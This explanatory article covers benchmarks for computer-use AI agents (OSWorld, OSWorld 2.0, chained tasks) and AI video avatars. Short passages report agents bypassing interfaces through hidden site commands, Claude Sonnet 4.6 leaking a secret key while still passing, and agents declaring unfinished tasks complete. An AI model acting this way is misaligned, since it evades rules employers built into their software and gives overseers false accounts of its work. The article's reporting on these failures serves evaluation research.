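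When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine. It might compare a saved spreadsheet with a correct copy, or check that Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. Only the final state counts, so an agent gets the same mark whether it fills the blank cells by dragging, using a formula or writing a program. This is fair, but most damage along the way doesn't lower the mark. An agent that filled the cells correctly but deleted another file would probably still pass. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they paid little attention to harmful side effects in their checks.

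Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature requested, and the agent has to recognise this. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score 8 per cent. In 2024 the best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8 per cent, and the best model overall, GPT-4 using the accessibility tree, scored 12.2 per cent.

The reasons for failure are more informative than the scores. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found inaccurate clicks in more than three-quarters of them. The model often wrote a sensible plan and then missed the button. Moving or shrinking the windows, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut its success rate by 60 to 80 per cent on 28 tasks that it handled relatively well. This was fairly good evidence, at least on short tasks, for Aschenbrenner's view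 that the model already had most of the intelligence it needed and was limited by the interface.

The human baseline in the same study comes from computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36 per cent), with a median time of 112 seconds per task.

These students' results reflect their inexperience with the software. They completed about 85 per cent of the tasks that took under a minute, but only half of those that took over three minutes. The longer tasks made up 30 per cent of the test but more than half of the failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that audited OSWorld, suspects that much of the extra time was spent learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Someone who had used the same spreadsheet program for ten years would probably do much better on the spreadsheet tasks.

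### What the 2025 repair changed

By mid-2025, users had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld. Some arose because websites had changed. The car-rental site Budget.com had begun showing CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed an export feature that one task needed. In other cases the makers of the test hadn't thought of every solution. They had marked a request to customise the VS Code editor's background as impossible, but models found that an extension could do it.

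About ten people spent two months on the repairs, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The team replaced websites that blocked agents, moved booking dates further ahead, and rewrote checkers to accept more correct answers and ignore trivial differences in colour or formatting. They also clarified ambiguous instructions. They gave the example of a request to fill "all blank cells", which could mean every empty cell on the sheet or only those in a certain range. The version of the spreadsheet task that Epoch AI later quoted specifies the range.

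Finally, the team moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. A full run now takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. The team also began running submitted agents itself, so developers could compare scores obtained under the same conditions.

Many of the reports came from companies whose models the test ranks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. Developers have much more reason to complain when a checker rejects a correct answer than when it accepts a wrong one. Each repair was probably justified, but together the repairs may have raised scores.

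XLANG Lab didn't measure the human baseline again for the repaired test. The *OSWorld* project page still quotes the figure of about 72 per cent from the original study, so agents' scores on the repaired test are being compared with human scores on the faulty one. The students in that study failed 102 tasks. If faults that have since been fixed caused 20 of those failures, the human score on the repaired test would be about 78 per cent, which is higher than GPT-5.4's.

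The tasks have also kept changing, so scores from 2024 and 2026 don't really come from the same test. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July update also changed most of the instructions, and that the team had since edited about another 10 per cent of them.

### The climb from 12 to 90 per cent

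Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results the OSWorld team has verified, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026) mostly collects figures developers publish. These two sources and the announcements from AGI, Inc., OpenAI and Simular (2025), another company that builds agents, show how quickly scores rose.

| Date | System | Score (%) | Settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
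| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2 | Original test; accessibility tree; 15 steps | Xie and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 | Repaired test; 100 steps; average of four runs | Steel.dev |
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3 | 360 tasks; trained partly on OSWorld tasks | AGI, Inc. |
| December 2025 | Agent S | 72.6 | 100 steps; ten attempts at each task | Simular |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | Repaired test; screenshots, mouse and keyboard | OpenAI |
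| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 | Repaired test; 100 steps; code allowed; one run | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | Repaired test; 100 steps; no separate coding tool; one run | Yutori |

OSAgent was apparently the first system to exceed the human baseline, 18 months after Xie and colleagues published it. Two months later, Simular announced that its agent "outperforms humans", based on a lead of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than one task.

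The settings in the table can affect the score as much as the model does. In the OSWorld team's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 per cent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100. Simular's 72.6 per cent came from a system that made ten attempts at each task and selected one. With a single attempt, a version of the same agent averaged 66.0 per cent, below the baseline. An employer could reasonably let an agent make ten attempts on a copy of a spreadsheet, but not when the task is to send an email.

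The harness can also change a score by several points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 per cent, just below the human baseline, when the OSWorld team tested it in March 2026. It scored 78.5 per cent, well above the baseline, in a revised harness that Anthropic used later. Steel.dev warns that scores from the revised harness aren't directly comparable with older ones.

Progress since the summer of 2026 is harder to see. Steel.dev's list, updated in October, has Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1 per cent, almost level with Fable 5, and three Anthropic models between 85.0 and 85.4. Scores this close might mean that the companies' models are similarly skilled, or that the test leaves little room for higher scores.

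### Why passing the baseline proved less than it seemed

The most obvious limitation is that the tasks are small. According to Epoch AI, the median OSWorld task needs six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, and only 12 per cent of tasks need more than 20. A typical task is to colour the background of an already open image green. An office job contains many steps like this, but someone also has to decide which ones are needed.

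Small error rates also compound over longer work. If a piece of work consisted of ten such tasks and an agent had an 86 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only 22 per cent of the time. The true rate would be higher if the agent caught its own mistakes, and lower if the difficult part was choosing the tasks. The later *OSWorld2.0* has tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

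#### Faulty and ambiguous tasks

Epoch AI did its audit after the repair, when the best scores were just under 70 per cent. One of its researchers classified every task, and another checked a sample. They concluded that about 10 per cent of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the agent is told to look for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a noon pick-up, which isn't in the instruction. In another, a user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the checker accepts any reduction, including one that makes the sheet unreadable.

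The first kind of error lowers agents' scores and the second raises them. Together they make small differences in score meaningless. GPT-5.4 led the students by 2.6 percentage points, or about nine tasks, while the audit's estimate implies that about 36 tasks are seriously faulty. The errors also make scores near the top hard to interpret. If no agent could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be about 90 per cent, roughly the leader's score. Some faulty tasks are easy to pass, so the leader must still be failing some sound tasks, but its score doesn't show how many.

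Many other tasks are ambiguous without being broken. One asks the agent to align the first text box on each of three slides. The two auditors disagreed about whether this clearly meant the text inside the box or the box itself. Epoch AI notes that the auditor who knew more about the type of document usually found the request clearer. Interpreting vague requests is part of any office job, but a real assistant could ask what the manager meant, whereas an agent in OSWorld has to guess and can fail the task even if its guess is reasonable.

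#### Tasks that need little clicking

Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15 per cent of the tasks entirely by typing commands into a terminal. For another 30 per cent, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. The spreadsheet task is one of these, since a few lines of Python can fill the blank cells. Removing an agent's coding tools doesn't necessarily prevent this. The auditors saw some models download spreadsheet packages even though their harness had no coding tools.

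Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) goes further and argues that agents mostly avoid the interface. The company, which is working on a different approach, says earlier benchmarks suited agents because they offered static environments, clean text descriptions and a few predefined actions. That description doesn't fit OSWorld well, since it runs real programs and allows any mouse or keyboard action. But the concern that agents use scripts instead of the interface is justified, and it is possible to estimate how much scripts could distort the scores.

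Suppose an agent completed all of the 45 per cent of tasks that need little clicking. It could then match GPT-5.4's overall score of 75 per cent by completing only about 55 per cent of the rest. The students scored between 70 and 75 per cent on every type of program, so GPT-5.4 could have beaten them overall while doing considerably worse on the tasks that require the mouse. Under the same assumption, Fable 5's overall score of 86 per cent implies about 75 per cent on the remaining tasks, which is close to the human figure. The objection, which was strong when agents first passed the baseline, is now much weaker.

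An overall OSWorld score is still a poor guide to how well an agent would use software that accepts no commands, such as the clerk's purchasing portal.

#### Tuning to a public test

Anyone can download the OSWorld tasks, along with the checkers and the correct files. Because the virtual machines are connected to the internet, an agent could fetch the answer during the test, although Epoch AI knew of no case of this. A more realistic concern is that developers will train their agents on the tasks. AGI, Inc. says that it trained OSAgent on OSWorld tasks as well as artificial ones. Ng wants to prevent this kind of tuning by keeping the job secret.

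Training an agent on a task with a faulty checker can teach it the wrong answer. One OSWorld task asks for the median of a column of prices after filling in any missing values with the average. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the checker's stored answer is 24.93. An agent that reasons correctly fails this task, and reinforcement learning on it would reward agents for giving the wrong answer.

Developers can also tune a model for this kind of work without using the test tasks. H Company's Holo3, a model specialised for computer use, scored 80.4 per cent in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its full name, Holo3-35B-A3B, indicates that it has 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with only about 3 billion active at a time, which is small for a modern model. Since a small specialist model can evidently learn short desktop tasks very well, a high score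 is weak evidence of general intelligence.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to unfamiliar software. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, a customer reports testing the model on about 30,000 web portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations. It succeeded on the first attempt 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 79 per cent for earlier computer-use models. This is a testimonial in a product launch, and the portals all serve similar purposes. But it is hard to see how anyone could have tuned a model to each of 30,000 obscure websites, and these sites are probably more like the clerk's portal than anything in OSWorld is.

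#### What agents still get wrong

Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures. About 15 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because a checker had rejected a valid solution. Among the real failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in carrying out actions. The sample is small and covers several benchmarks, so it can't be compared directly with the GPT-4V failures of 2024, but it suggests that agents have become much better at clicking and that their judgement is now more often the problem.

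Agents also make mistakes when clicking. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to assess whether agents achieved each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on this measure, compared with 83.4 per cent on OSWorld. Errors across models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Part of the gap may arise because agents sometimes reach the right result by a route the subgoals don't cover, such as a script. The measure is still useful to an employer, because an agent that clicks on the wrong things before reaching the right result can do harm that OSWorld's final check would miss.

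## Testing work that takes hours

OSWorld's tasks take people a couple of minutes, so they barely test whether an agent can keep track of what it was asked to do. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests longer work with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single commands such as a click or a keystroke) per task, whereas the original tasks needed about 30. When the test came out in June 2026, the leading agents could complete around 80 per cent of the short tasks, but none completed more than 20.6 per cent of the long ones.

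### A simulated workplace

The agent still works on a virtual Ubuntu desktop, but the researchers also built and hosted 31 websites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for visa applications and insurance claims. Because they run the sites themselves, nobody else can redesign a page or block the agent. Such changes broke many of the original tasks. The researchers also made the records agree across sites, so a receipt in the inbox matches a charge at the bank.

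In ten of the 108 tasks, an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. In six, a document is missing or two records conflict, and the agent has to ask a simulated user, which is a language model that answers only from the facts the researchers gave it. These features make the test more like office work, but they are fairly rare.

The tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, which mostly test the final state of the files and websites. A language model judges what a script can't, such as whether an email is appropriate, and these judgements make up about 12 per cent of the total score. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the two ways of reporting results. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met per task, including tasks the agent doesn't finish.

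About 90 per cent of the tasks came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself. The researchers interviewed few practitioners because interviews were expensive. The tasks, which the researchers describe as authentic workflows, therefore reflect what a careful outsider thinks a job involves. The mix of tasks also differs from that of most offices, since research, education and creative production account for more than 40 per cent.

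Two annotators worked through every task and recorded how long it took, but the headline results don't include a human score. This makes it hard to assess the researchers' conclusion that agents are "far from professional-level computer use". A professional new to the company would probably miss some of the 27 checkpoints too, as the professionals did in Barres and colleagues' simulated workdays.

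### An expense claim from start to finish

One task resembles the accounts clerk's work. The user attended NeurIPS 2025, gave a talk at Stanford on the same trip, and wants to claim for registration, flights and accommodation. The receipts are in the inbox and the charges in the bank account. The travel policy is open on the screen, and the user mentions that an earlier claim contains their personal details. A new email can arrive partway through, and the agent then has to revise the claim.

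In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent starts by reading the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. The agent can't guess these codes, and it doesn't enter them until almost 300 steps later.

The agent then turns to the inbox, which holds emails from the conference, the airline, Stanford and Airbnb. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for tax above the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could mistake any of three other figures for the total. At step 139 the agent opens the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by travel and checks two flights and two Airbnb stays against their receipts.

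The policy also requires supporting documents. The agent writes a short Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word files, and at step 290 it begins the claim form. It enters five expenses, attaches the files, picks an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

The agent made a mistake about the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. It received a partial score of 0.76 but failed the task on the binary measure.

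How much this failure matters depends on whether someone catches the errors. An accounts office could return the claim with a query, and correcting two details is far less work than preparing the whole claim. But someone has to find the errors first, and the submitted form looks complete. Another task is an application for a student visa form, where a wrong entry could go unnoticed until the authorities reject the application. Binary completion is therefore the better measure for a drop-in worker, who should need little supervision. The partial score is more useful for tracking progress because it shows improvement on tasks that agents can't yet finish.

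### The launch results

The best agent at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, with 20.6 per cent binary completion and a partial score of 54.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 13.0 and 49.5 per cent respectively. Completed tasks receive full marks in the partial score, so these figures imply that Opus 4.8 met about 43 per cent of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't complete, and GPT-5.5 about 42 per cent. Opus 4.8 therefore scored higher almost entirely because it finished more tasks.

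Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or about $350 for each task it completed. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, or almost $200 for each one completed. A person paid $40 an hour would cost about $64 for a task of median length, so in June neither agent would have saved an employer money, even before paying someone to check its work.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed more than 10 per cent of the tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed more than three-quarters of the shortest tasks. Of the tasks that a person could do in half an hour, only one in nine was easy for agents.

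The limit on steps also affects the ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores at three limits. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 20.3. With 500 steps, they scored 49.5 and 49.1. GPT-5.5 put several commands into each step, while Opus 4.7 in these runs issued one at a time, so a low limit cut off much more of its work.

### How the agents failed

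Yuan and colleagues found that agents often failed because they forgot an instruction, such as a required file format, or overlooked something that changed while they were working. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code.

In one task, the agent is an accountant filling in a purchase-order form according to a manager's rules. While it reads the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. She later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, so the agent has to correct its earlier entries. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed an approval from another colleague.

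Agents also often guessed when they should have asked. In the visa task, a student has to show funds of $18,000, but the bank certificate on the desktop is for $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway, while Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user about it. In one run, the user then supplied a new certificate, and Opus 4.7 pointed out details that many human assistants would have missed: the certificate had the same account number and date as the old one and came from a hidden folder.

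The models were worse at checking their own work. None spent more than 7 per cent of its effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. An agent might read an expense policy correctly at the start and then submit a claim without checking it against the policy.

The researchers conclude that agents are weakest when information is hidden, changing or contradictory. They base this mainly on their reading of individual runs, and the raw scores give it little support. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks that change partway through, about twice their overall rate, but only two of the 22 tasks that involve following a tutorial. The researchers rightly warn that raw scores can mislead, since an agent may fail before it reaches the difficult part or find a way around it. But ten tasks are also too few to show that changing information is a particular weakness.

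Some failures came from the way agents see. In one task, an advertisement drifts around a hotel-booking site, covering the page. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks, but by then the advertisement has moved. A person would close it without thinking. In another task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out of a 19-second video. The agent can't watch the video, so it looks at sample frames and estimates where the spiders are in between. At one point it covers the right side of the picture while the spider is on the left.

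GPT-5.5 got past the drifting advertisement by reading the website's code, finding a hidden command for opening the checkout and sending the booking details directly. It received full marks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, so OSWorld 2.0, like the original test, is a weak guide to how well agents can use software that accepts no commands. Employers might also object, because an agent that bypasses a form also bypasses the rules the company built into it.

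A model could also get full marks while doing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to upload a programming project to GitLab, a code-hosting site. It saw a secret access key in one of the files but uploaded it with everything else, and still met every checkpoint. A separate safety check caught the leak.

Newer models may be better at this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks focused questions when the answer matters and keeps track of earlier constraints when instructions change. On OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

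### How small errors add up

Small errors compound over the steps of one long task just as they do over a series of short ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It will complete a 30-step task 74 per cent of the time (0.99^30), but a 318-step task only 4 per cent of the time. Likewise, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints will meet all of them 25 per cent of the time.

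This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at any other, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the same agent caught and fixed half of its errors, it would complete 20 per cent of the 318-step tasks. If it fixed nine in ten, it would complete 73 per cent, almost the same share as for 30-step tasks. It wouldn't have to click any more accurately to do this, so the lack of effort agents put into repair in June was a serious weakness.

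*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes an agent check its work. The harness divides the job among a manager, an executor and an auditor, all running on the same model. The manager keeps a written record of the task and assigns one piece of it to the executor, which starts with a fresh memory. The auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks the piece complete only if the auditor confirms it.

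With this harness, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus fully completed 8.3 per cent of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, up from 2.8 per cent, or nine tasks instead of three. On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 went from 20.0 to 34.3 per cent. The auditing may not account for all of Qwen's improvement, because the new harness also assigns some work to an executor that types commands. Still, the models were unchanged, so their earlier scores understated what they could do.

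Errors also tend to cluster, which is another reason the simple calculation goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, for example, describes a test of legal work in which a partner gives an associate a short request and a pile of documents. A typical task has 56 grading criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.8 per cent of all criteria and met every criterion in 19.1 per cent of tasks. If the criteria were independent, it would meet every criterion in a typical task only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and even in the shortest tasks, which have 23 criteria, only 11 per cent of the time. The model must be getting some tasks entirely right and missing several criteria together in others, perhaps because one misunderstanding spoils a whole document.

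Independence is a better approximation when the parts of a job are largely unrelated. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined short OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four. When GPT-5.5 received the tasks one at a time, it completed 63 per cent of the tasks and 31 per cent of the chains. If its results had been independent and the three chain lengths equally common, it would have completed about 27 per cent of the chains. When it received all the tasks in a chain at once, it completed 49 per cent of the tasks and 15 per cent of the chains, compared with about 14 per cent expected under the same assumptions.

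But the success rate on each task also seems to have fallen. Leading models were completing around 80 per cent of OSWorld tasks given on their own, although the chains use only about half of those tasks, so the comparison is rough. In 15 per cent of the failures that Siu and colleagues examined in the one-at-a-time version, the agent did almost nothing on a later task and then declared it finished. Multiplying short-task scores to estimate performance on a long job will miss this kind of failure.

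### Scores since the launch

Agents improved quickly over the following months. Half of the results below come from Steel.dev, which collects scores from developers and others. These include runs by Snorkel AI, which supplied research and data support for the benchmark. Some developers use only the tasks that work without an internet connection, called the offline subset. The partial and binary columns measure different things, so scores are comparable only within a column and under similar conditions.

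| System | Partial score (%) | Binary completion (%) | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | June version | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | June version | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 | 27.3 | Run by Snorkel AI | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 31.4 | Run by Snorkel AI | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | August version; Meta's harness | Steel.dev |
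| Simular Sai | 73.0 | 28.3 | Run by Simular | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | Not given | August version, offline subset; best of three runs | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | Not given | August version, offline subset | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 39.6 | August version, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | August version, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |

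Claude Opus 5's two binary results are eight points apart. Anthropic had found faults in the task set-up and grading scripts, reported them to the benchmark's makers, and tested its models with the faults fixed. Other details of the runs may also have contributed to the gap. Fable 5.1's 41.7 per cent is hard to compare with anyone else's score because of the fixes, even though the fixes may well be correct. However, Fable 5.1 received zero on any task where its safety filters intervened, which probably lowered its score a little.

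Judging by their leads over Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman linked to AGI, are about equally good at long computer tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both list Opus 5 under conditions close to those they used for their own models. OpenAI gives it a partial score of 70.2 per cent on the offline subset, 2.4 points below Astra. In Anthropic's runs, it is 2.5 points below Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1 and Astra directly gives Fable 5.1 a lead of more than five points on the partial score, but that comparison is less fair.

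Google's Gemini 4 Argon is slightly behind both, at least on the partial score. In late November, Steel.dev's list had no result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores here may understate what the best public models can do.

Speed and cost have changed as much as accuracy. In OpenAI's simulation of normal response times, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full set takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task, while Opus 4.8 had cost about $350 in June. The $56 is less than the $64 a person would cost at $40 an hour, but an employer would still have to find out which 28 per cent of the tasks the agent had completed.

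Fable 5.1 also met more of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't complete, about 62 per cent compared with about 43 per cent for Opus 4.8 in June. The changes to the tasks explain some of this increase.

### Task length in other kinds of work

METR tracks AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete with about 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ma and colleagues report METR figures showing that this length has doubled roughly every seven months, and recently about every four. That trend may not extend to remote work in general.

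The trend comes mainly from software tasks, where success depends largely on how long the task takes a person. Yuan and colleagues found that this pattern holds only partly for computer use. Agents took more steps on longer tasks, but a moving advertisement could stop them on a task that a person would finish in minutes. In June, the leading models completed about 80 per cent of two-minute desktop tasks and less than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0's shortest group, which take up to 45 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore between two and 45 minutes, even though coding agents were already working for hours on single projects. Fable 5.1's score suggests that this length has since increased a good deal, but Anthropic doesn't break the result down by task length.

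*Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark from 2026, tests agents on long professional tasks in 55 fields. When it was new, every agent scored zero on its hardest level, according to besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*. By September, OpenAI was reporting overall scores of 59.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7 for Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI lists this exam under computer use, but most of it doesn't depend on a graphical interface. Agents may also type commands, write code and connect directly to other programs, and according to Yuan and colleagues, graphical software is the main tool in only 34 per cent of the public tasks. If the full exam has the same mix, an agent could in principle match Astra's score without completing any of the tasks that rely mainly on graphical software. The exam is therefore better evidence of how well agents do professional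 work on a computer by any method than of how well they use graphical software. An employer whose purchasing portal works only through a graphical interface would learn more from OSWorld 2.0, provided someone checked how the agent earned its score.

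## Testing presence in a live video call

An agent that filled in the purchasing portal perfectly would still have to join the team call and explain the month's total to a manager who keeps interrupting. The desktop benchmarks don't include live conversation, so researchers and companies test it separately, usually by asking whether people mistake the AI for a human. In its October 2026 announcement, *Griffin*, Tavus, a company that sells AI avatars, reported that 48 per cent of participants thought they had talked to a real person after a one-minute video call with its new model.

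A system can look human on a video call without being useful on it, or the reverse. It can show a lifelike face without using AI to choose what it says.

### Who chooses the words

A driven avatar, such as Google's Likeness, is a synthetic face or voice controlled by a person. According to virtual.reality.news, Likeness users scan their face with a phone, and headset sensors then animate the copy during calls. The software has to track the face accurately, but the user does all the listening, thinking and talking.

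An AI chooses an autonomous avatar's words and reactions. Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI clones would attend meetings for their owners. The following year, a clone with his face opened one of Zoom's earnings calls, but Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) point out in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* that it was a recording. It delivered prepared remarks and couldn't respond to questions, so Yuan had to reply himself when an analyst complimented it.

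A realistic face can deceive people on a video call without any intelligence behind it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were all deepfakes, and the employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. Prepared footage can be used to give instructions, but not to answer unexpected questions, such as why a total has changed.

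A convincing face on a video call is not evidence that an AI is doing the work. Testers have to check what is controlling the avatar, just as they have to check that no person is correcting the AI's spreadsheets.

### How an autonomous avatar works

Most autonomous avatars are chains of separate components. Suppose the manager asks, "Why has the March total gone up?"

1. A speech recogniser turns her question into text. Some systems also have a component that watches her or her screen. Tavus has one called Raven-1, which takes in voice, video and screen together.
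2. A turn-taking component decides whether she has finished speaking.
3. A language model reads the text and writes a reply.
4. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into a voice.
5. A rendering model moves a face in time with the voice. Tavus's renderer, Phoenix-4.5, takes 134 milliseconds to turn sound into video and can create a new face from a single image.

Deciding when to speak is hard. According to Tavus' *Interactive avatars*, most commercial systems wait for a silence of a certain length. A short wait makes the system interrupt people who have only paused to think, while a long one leaves an awkward gap before every reply. *VideoFDB*, a benchmark by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, gives the example of a speaker who falls silent for 1.5 seconds in the middle of a question. A system that relied on silence alone would have to wait longer than that to avoid interrupting,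 so all its replies would be at least 1.5 seconds late.

English speakers leave only about 250 milliseconds between turns, according to earlier research that Barrington and colleagues cite. That is too short to plan a sentence, so people must start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. They predict the end of a turn from grammar, intonation and eye movements. Some newer turn-taking components are also designed to predict who should speak next.

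Chains have two other weaknesses. They lose information at each step, so if the manager says "fine" in a tone that means the opposite, the language model may see only the word "fine". And a chain that starts working only after she stops talking can't nod or murmur agreement while she speaks. Mazumdar and colleagues tested chained avatars on clips from real two-person video calls and found that they couldn't react during the other person's turn. The avatars' responses also came 2.8 to 3.5 seconds later than those of the people in the original calls.

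Griffin replaces the chain with a single model that takes in and produces sound and video at the same time, a design engineers call "full-duplex". Antipov (2026) describes the preview version, Griffin-Lite, in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо*, an article on a Russian security news site. Griffin-Lite produces video in pieces of about 320 milliseconds and keeps watching and listening throughout, so it can nod while the manager is talking, wait through a pause, or stop when she interrupts. Its face takes 0.43 seconds on average to react to a sound.

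Tavus also advertises a delay of under 600 milliseconds between one speaker and the next on its chained platform. That is less than a sixth of the average delay that Barrington and colleagues measured in 200 calls with avatars from Tavus and another company, HeyGen. Newer components may explain some of the difference, and the advertised figure may also depend on a good connection and a fast language model.

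| Speaker | Delay | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People speaking English | About 0.25 s | Gap between speakers | Barrington and colleagues |
| Tavus and HeyGen avatars | 3.79 s on average | Gap between speakers | Barrington and colleagues |
| Chained avatars | 2.8–3.5 s | Lag behind the person in the original call | Mazumdar and colleagues |
| Tavus's chained platform | Under 0.6 s | Gap between speakers, as advertised | Tavus |
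| Griffin-Lite | 0.43 s | Time from a sound to a reaction in the face | Antipov |

Griffin's figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a face can react before the model has generated an answer. People do this too, by raising their eyebrows or saying "hmm" while they think.

Fast replies also leave little time for thought. To explain the March total properly, an AI may have to open the payments spreadsheet and find two versions of an order, which takes much longer than a quarter of a second. One solution is to let a slower process do the work while the conversation continues. In September, Google announced an avatar that takes this approach (Chang and Zheng, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*). The avatar can operate other software and fetch data in the background while it talks, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make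 support bots feel*. For example, it could check a guest into a hotel during the chat. Google offers it to businesses, mainly for customer service.

*VideoFDB* is an attempt to measure how well such systems handle the unspoken side of a conversation. It has 237 clips covering 11 kinds of behaviour, such as laughter, pauses and nods. One set of scores, out of five, is for noticing what the other person does, and another is for reacting with an appropriate voice and face. According to Antipov, Griffin-Lite scored 3.73 for noticing, against 4.20 for people, and 3.83 for reacting, against 3.92. If these scores are accurate, Griffin-Lite reacts almost as well as a person but notices less. However, a language model assigns the scores, partly from transcripts and written descriptions of the video, and it may overlook a strange movement that a person would notice at once.

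### Typed and spoken conversation

AI can already pass for human in typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a design close to Turing's. Each judge typed to a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time.

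With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56 per cent, not significantly different from chance. GPT-4o, without a persona, scored 21 per cent, slightly below the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, so the test measures something other than capability. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Cameron Jones says that, with the right prompts, the models could show the same tone, humour and fallibility as people. Turing also expected that a machine might have to make mistakes to pass.

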